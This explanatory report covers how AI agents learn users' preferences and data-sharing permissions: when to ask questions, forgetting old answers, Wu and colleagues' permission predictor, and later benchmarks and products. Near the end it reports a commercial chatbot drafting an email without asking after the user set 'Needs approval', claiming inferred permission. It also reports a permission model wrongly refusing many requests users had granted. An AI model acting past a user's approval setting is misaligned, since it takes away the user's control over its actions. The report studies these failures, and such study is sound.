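Computer-using agents did worse in *PersonaCUABench* (2026). Users often left out requirements when they asked for information, but only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of these cases. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% something the user had already said, and 23% something the user did not require.

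Asking didn't reliably help. On the same tasks, four models did better when they asked and five did worse. The simulated user may partly explain this, because 9% of its answers conflicted with the task. The agents responded to explicit instructions. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first and in 16% where the user told them to go ahead.

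*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines the two measures in one score, Ask-F1:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This score penalizes both silence and constant questions, but it ignores how serious each problem is. Suppose a task has ten gaps that only the user can fill. One agent asks five questions, all necessary, and fills five gaps. Another asks 20, half of them unnecessary, and fills all ten. Both score 0.67. If a question takes 2 minutes and each unfilled gap leads to a 20-minute mistake, the user loses 110 minutes with the first agent and 40 with the second. Designers should therefore choose between agents based on the effects of questions and mistakes in their own application.

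### Preferences that change

A model that is well calibrated on past choices can become wrong when the user's tastes change. Peters and colleagues assume that the order of a user's choices doesn't matter, so a choice from three years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. They describe this assumption as common in preference models.

The simple model from the section on pooling predicts acceptance with probability (a + 1)/(n + 2) after a acceptances in n answers. After 20 acceptances in 20 answers, this probability is 95%. If the user then starts to dislike these offers, an agent with an 85% threshold keeps accepting them until the user has corrected it three times.

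The agent can learn faster by gradually forgetting old answers. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, a long run of acceptances counts as only ten. The model's certainty is then 92%, and a single correction lowers it to 83%, so the agent starts asking again. But its certainty can never exceed 92%, so for a decision with a 95% threshold, the agent would have to ask every time, even if the user's tastes never changed.

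Peters and Ketter suggest using a model's uncertainty to find inconsistencies over time, which they note may come from changing tastes or from several people sharing an account. If one person's tastes have changed, the agent should ask about the new preference and give old answers less weight. If several people share the account, it should ask who is making the decision and keep a separate model for each person.

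### Mistakes that nobody reports

Forgetting helps only if the user corrects the agent. The agent gets an answer when it asks but may hear nothing when it acts alone, so most of its feedback is about decisions it was unsure of, and its most confident predictions go untested. If it also treats silence as approval, it can become overconfident, as explained earlier.

One remedy is for the agent to ask occasionally about decisions it would otherwise make alone. Suppose it checks one in 20, chosen at random, and each check takes the user 2 minutes. If the agent is really right 97% of the time, each check prevents an expected loss of 0.6 minutes, so checking takes a net average of about four seconds per decision. If it is right only 85% of the time, each check prevents an expected loss of 3 minutes, which is more time than the check takes.

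Checks reveal problems slowly. It takes 19 checks, and therefore 380 decisions, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake by an agent that is wrong 15% of the time. Even then, one mistake proves little, since an agent that is wrong 3% of the time has a 44% chance of making at least one in 19 checks. Someone who orders lunch every working day would wait a year and a half for this much evidence. For a yearly tariff choice, the designers would have to combine checks from many users, which again shows only the average across those users.

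When the agent checks with the user, it should present the options without marking the one it prefers, because many users approve suggestions by habit. This is worth doing even though it makes the question slower to answer.

The other main remedy is the undo button discussed earlier, since each reversal is also an observation. For this to work, the agent must notify the user of what it has done, which is itself a small interruption. A weekly summary would interrupt less than a notice after every action, but some mistakes would then be too old to undo. The agent could delay non-urgent actions until the user has had a chance to see the summary.

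For irreversible actions, Lin and colleagues describe a cruder safeguard, which is to withhold whole classes of action from the agent according to their risk, however certain the agent is in a particular case. An agent might be free to choose between tariffs that the household can cancel at any time, but have to ask before signing any twelve-month contract. The agent then asks even when it would have chosen correctly, but the rule limits the damage when it is confidently wrong.

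## How well can an agent predict what data its user will let it share?

An agent that books a flight may need its user's name, date of birth, passport number and card details, and may pass them to several outside services. The user would soon tire of being asked about every item, but an agent that shared everything would send some users' passport scans to services they distrust. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2025) tests whether a model can make these decisions for the user. The study combines most of the steps discussed so far. Its model learns from a few of each person's choices, adds evidence from similar people, and can leave doubtful cases to the user.

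### How the researchers collected decisions

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 American adults through Prolific, an online research platform, and kept 203. Participants spent about 18 minutes on a website where they imagined that they were training a personal assistant. The scenarios covered eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance. Each began with a query, such as a request to retrieve last year's tax filing. To answer it, the assistant wanted to share several items of data with a tool, a piece of software that does part of the task. For each item, participants chose one of four answers:

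- "Yes, always share"
- "Yes, but ask me next time"
- "No, but ask me next time"
- "No, never share"

Each participant answered 20 of these queries. In five of them, the assistant also asked for data the task did not need, and a warning reminded participants that this could happen.

The scenarios were invented, so participants risked nothing by granting a request. The researchers also asked participants about their attitudes to privacy at the start, to make them think about privacy as carefully as they would in real life. A user in a hurry might grant more requests.

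### How the predictor works

The first part of the predictor is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its prompt contains the user's age range, gender, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy, followed by a record of the user's earlier decisions. The model predicts whether the user would grant a new request and outputs a confidence level for that prediction.

The second part uses collaborative filtering, a form of pooling common in recommender systems. It gives every user and every kind of request a list of numbers, then repeatedly averages users' numbers with those of the requests they have decided on, so that people who make similar decisions end up with similar numbers. To score a new request, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the request's matching number and adds the products, as do the reward models that describe a user by a few weights. It predicts a grant if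 the score is above a cutoff and a refusal otherwise.

The filter can't score a kind of data that nobody has yet decided on, but the language model can. Wu and colleagues therefore combined the two by adding the filter's suggestions to the language model's prompt as further examples. They added only the confident suggestions, which came from score ranges where the filter wrongly granted and wrongly refused less than 5% of requests. These suggestions covered 35% of requests, and adding the rest made the combined predictor less accurate.

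### Accuracy after a few queries

For the test, the researchers kept only "always share" and "never share" answers from participants who had given such answers on at least five queries. This left 7,563 decisions by 181 people. They divided each person's queries into five parts and predicted the decisions in each part from the other four. They then repeated the test with less of each person's history in the prompt.

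| Queries in the user's history | Accuracy | Wrongly granted, of requests the user refused | Wrongly refused, of requests the user granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 84% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 (full history) | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The first few queries raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, while the second half of the history added only about three. But one query involves several decisions. Each participant made about 42 of the recorded decisions, and a quarter of the available history contained about eight on average. An agent that asks a few questions per session would need several sessions to collect eight.

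Wrong refusals fell much faster than wrong grants at first. This may be because eight decisions typically include only two or three refusals for the agent to learn from.

The early figures may also be too high for a new user. Wu and colleagues describe shortening the history in the language model's prompt, but not in the filter's training data. If the filter still learned from a user's full history, its suggestions would have passed some of that information to the language model.

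Users granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that always granted them would be right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model with no history. However, that program would make 31 wrong grants per 100 requests, while the model would make about nine wrong grants and 24 wrong refusals. The model is therefore the better choice if a wrong grant does at least 12% more harm than a wrong refusal, which seems likely for passport numbers.

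A rule that predicts the most common answer for each kind of data would be harder to beat. Wu and colleagues don't report the rule's accuracy, but they report how much participants' answers varied. If a share m of people give the more common of two answers, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), so m can be estimated from it.

| Kind of data | Most common answer (estimated) | Combined predictor |
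|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 97% | 100% |
| Travel destination | 93% | 95.5% |
| Travel itinerary | 62% | 75.9% |
| Employment details | 54% | 63.6% |
| Payment method details | 63% | 59.1% |

The two columns may not cover exactly the same answers, so this comparison is rough. It suggests that personalization can add about 10 to 14 points when people disagree, but may do worse than the common answer for payment details. Some of the overall 85.1% comes from requests that nearly everyone grants, where the agent doesn't need a model of the individual.

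### How many requests the agent could handle alone

Wu and colleagues also tested letting each predictor decide only the requests on which it is confident. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption that a question takes 2 minutes and a mistake takes 20, so asking about all 100 requests would take 200 minutes.

| Predictor | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy when confident | Coverage | Minutes per 100 requests |
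|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% | 168 |
| Language model alone | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% | 200 |
| Combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% | 177 |

With the combined predictor, the agent would decide roughly 26 of every 100 requests on its own and get one or two wrong. It would ask the user about the other 74, although its prediction would have been right for 82% of those. This saves the user only 23 minutes out of 200.

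The filter alone had higher coverage than the combined predictor and was more accurate when confident. An agent that acts only when it is confident might therefore gain nothing from the language model, except on kinds of data the filter has never seen. But these results may overstate how well the filter would perform in use. Its rates of wrong grants and wrong refusals in the test were both exactly 16.7%, which suggests that the researchers chose its cutoff using the test answers. An agent in use would have to choose the cutoff in advance.

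Across all requests, adding the filter to the language model raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, about as much as the results varied between rounds. Pooling might help more when a user has little history, as it did in Simpson and Gurevych's sushi experiment. Wu and colleagues report the learning curve only for the combined predictor, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

The coverage figures also leave out the requests on which users chose to be asked again. For data that the tasks needed, participants answered "always share" 33.8% of the time, "never share" 10.7% of the time, and one of the two "ask me next time" options about 55% of the time. If an agent respected all of those answers and handled 25.9% of the remaining requests alone, it would act without asking on only about one request in nine.

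Some people may have chosen "ask me next time" because they did not yet trust a new assistant, and might grant permanent permission later. Others may want to decide each time who sees their bank details. The predictor can't distinguish these two groups because it was trained only to predict a grant or a refusal. The test also excluded the 22 participants who gave too few permanent answers, and they may have been the people who most wanted to be asked.

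### Whose decisions the model gets wrong

Predictions were more than 90% accurate for 35.4% of users and perfect for 12.7%. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. These two groups did not differ significantly in their reported trust in AI, use of AI or concern about privacy. The best-predicted users had somewhat longer histories, averaging 11.7 queries compared with 9.4, and tended to make similar decisions across domains.

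For one user whose choices varied widely between domains, the model was right only 49% of the time. This person usually shared data about smart-home devices, travel and health, but not about social life, finance or shopping. The researchers think the user's history came mostly from one of these groups and the model applied the same pattern to the other. An agent could reduce such errors by asking at least one question in each domain before generalizing from the others.

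Wrong suggestions from similar users made the language model's predictions worse. The filter's confident suggestions were right 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted users and 89.5% for the worst. The language model followed nearly all the correct suggestions but also tended to follow the wrong ones, even though its prompt contained the user's own history. Users with unusual tastes are therefore at a disadvantage, as they are with the segment models.

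Wu and colleagues found that payment and identity data were difficult for a different reason, namely that people disagree about them and the model is too cautious. Of the requests users had granted, it refused 87.5% of those for payment details and 66.7% of those for driver's licence numbers. An agent that made these decisions alone would often fail to complete a purchase its user wanted. For employment details and travel history, the model instead granted 28.6% of the requests users had refused. In the social domain as a whole, it granted 23.3% of such requests.

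The researchers attribute the differences in accuracy between domains to how much each person's choices vary within a domain. This explanation fits finance, where choices varied a lot and accuracy was 81.5%. But accuracy was lowest in the smart-home domain, at 80.1%, even though about 85% of participants there either granted everything or refused everything. That domain had only one tool, for controlling lights, so the model may have had little relevant history.

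A wrong refusal usually does less harm than a wrong grant, because the user can still supply the missing data but can't take back a passport number once a dishonest service has it. An agent should therefore require more certainty to grant a request than to refuse it. If the harm of asking a question is rated 2, a wrong refusal 10 and a wrong grant 200, an agent following Horvitz's rule refuses when the probability that the user would allow sharing is below 20% and shares when it is above 99%. The 94.4% accuracy doesn't show whether the model could meet this standard, because it combines both kinds of error.

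### When users grant more than the task needs

Even a perfect prediction can be bad for the user. 97% of participants granted at least one request for unnecessary data, and nobody made the appropriate decision on every request. A model that learns from these decisions will learn to share data that the task doesn't need, and its predictions will still count as correct in the test.

Many of these grants seem to come from a mistake about what the task needed. Before deciding on permissions, participants had selected the data they thought some of the queries required. They shared an unnecessary item about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognized it wasn't. The 78% figure therefore partly measures how well people understand what a tool needs, and a better explanation might have changed their answers.

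Some of these grants were harmless. Participants shared the name of their online workspace in 89% of the cases where the task did not need it, which probably matters little. The researchers also used the list of data they had assigned to each tool to decide what was necessary. A user might reasonably want to share more, such as a seat preference with a travel service.

People also withheld data that tasks did need. They refused to share a child's name 65.1% of the time and a social security number 46.3% of the time. These refusals are probably better evidence of preferences, since many of those who refused had said they worried about privacy in that domain. The agent should respect such a refusal, even if that means leaving the task unfinished. For some data, it could instead use a dummy value, as Wu and colleagues suggest.

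An agent could first work out whether the task needs the data, and only then predict whether the user would share it. The first step doesn't require a model of the user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a language model reviewed 18 actions in a simulated day using only the task and its context. It referred 10 of them to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task and three that didn't. This is a small test, but it suggests that an agent could remove many unnecessary requests before using its preference model, which would also spare the user some questions.

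Users' preferences may also depend on how the agent behaves. Among Wu and colleagues' participants, 32% never chose "never share" when the assistant asked only for necessary data, compared with 21.2% when it also asked for unnecessary data. An agent that asks for too much in its first week may therefore make its user more guarded, which would affect the preferences it learns.

### Earlier assistants for phone permissions

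Mobile app permissions posed a smaller version of this problem a decade earlier. A typical user with 50 apps might have to set 100 or more permissions, according to *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, a summary by a team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team built an assistant that asked users some questions, assigned each user to one of seven profiles of like-minded people, and recommended settings. These profiles are segments in the sense used earlier.

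Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) describe this assistant in *Follow My Recommendations*. Its field test had 72 participants, of whom 49 received recommendations and 23 did not. *Systematic Review on Privacy Categorization* (2023) reports that users accepted 78.7% of the recommendations and revised only 5.1%. Those who received recommendations also settled on their permissions faster than those who did not.

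These results have an advantage over Wu and colleagues' survey because participants used the assistant rather than reading about an imaginary one. But the 78.7% figure does not measure predictive accuracy, because participants saw each recommendation before they decided, and some may have accepted it out of habit. Wu and colleagues' participants chose without seeing the model's prediction, so their answers are a better test of its accuracy.

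*Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (2014) compared personalized recommendations with the most common answers, which the newer study did not do. Its program, MyPrivacy, recommended privacy settings based on a user's answers. A control version looked identical but always recommended the most popular choice for each setting. Users preferred the personalized recommendations, which is evidence that personalization can offer more than good defaults, at least in users' own judgement.

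Phone permissions cover a short, fixed list of resources, such as location and contacts. Wu and colleagues' scenarios included 142 types of data, and an agent will encounter others that its designers never considered. The need to handle these new types is the main reason to add a language model to the older methods, even though the filter did well on familiar types.

### Later tests and current products

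*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models could predict 1,000 users' answers from Wu and colleagues' study and four others. The models received descriptions of the users but none of their earlier decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of answers across the five studies. This can't be compared directly with the 66.9% for users without a history, because most questions had four or five possible answers instead of two. But descriptions of users' attitudes and experience with AI improved accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, and demographic details helped least.

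Past decisions are more informative. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a person's earlier answers into a short description, tests whether the description predicts those answers, and revises it. It then uses the description to predict new answers. Accuracy reached 87% on a survey about smart-home assistants, and across five surveys it was 6 to 17 points higher than for a model without personal information. However, the smart-home survey had more than 100 answers per person, far more than a new user would give. The method's main advantage for an agent may be that users can read the description and correct it.

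Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, propose a different basis for deciding when to ask. Suppose a user has let the agent give a bank their full social security number to open an account. If the bank later asks for only part of the number for the same purpose, the agent can infer that the user would agree. Their system, ARIEL, works as follows:

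- A language model ranks kinds of data by sensitivity and recipients by trust, using the user's past decisions and general norms. It ranks senders and purposes in a similar way.
- For a new request, the system finds past requests that differ from it in at most one respect.
- It counts an earlier grant in favour of sharing if the new request is no more sensitive, and an earlier refusal against sharing if the new request is no less sensitive.
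- It follows the majority. If there is no majority, because no earlier decision applies or the counts are tied, it asks the user.

Flemings and colleagues report that this worked better than giving a language model the same history, and remained effective with as few as 20 earlier decisions. They calculated its accuracy only on the requests it decided, so a fair comparison must also account for how many it handed back. The system can explain each decision by pointing to an earlier one. But if the user carelessly allowed unnecessary data to be shared in that earlier decision, the system will repeat the mistake on other requests.

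Agents on the market mostly take other approaches. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents in the first half of 2026. Among the proposals, they single out the one by Wu and colleagues for predicting permissions from a limited set of the user's past decisions. The commercial agents tended either to ask often or to rely on a language model reviewer that users had little control over. In one case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the user had selected "Needs approval". Its stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the user's request.

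Michael and Roesner also warn about systems that turn a single decision into a lasting rule. Two of the proposals they reviewed update their rules from the user's choices but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update. An agent that learns permissions needs to let users do both, because their circumstances change and they may have granted a permission by mistake.

Research on learned permissions also extends beyond data sharing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, a system that uses software developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for input, and adapts as their preferences change. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published field trial of an agent that predicts each user's data permissions. Such a trial could record how often users reverse the agent's decisions, and whether those who chose "ask me next time" in a survey still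 want to be asked after a month of real requests.
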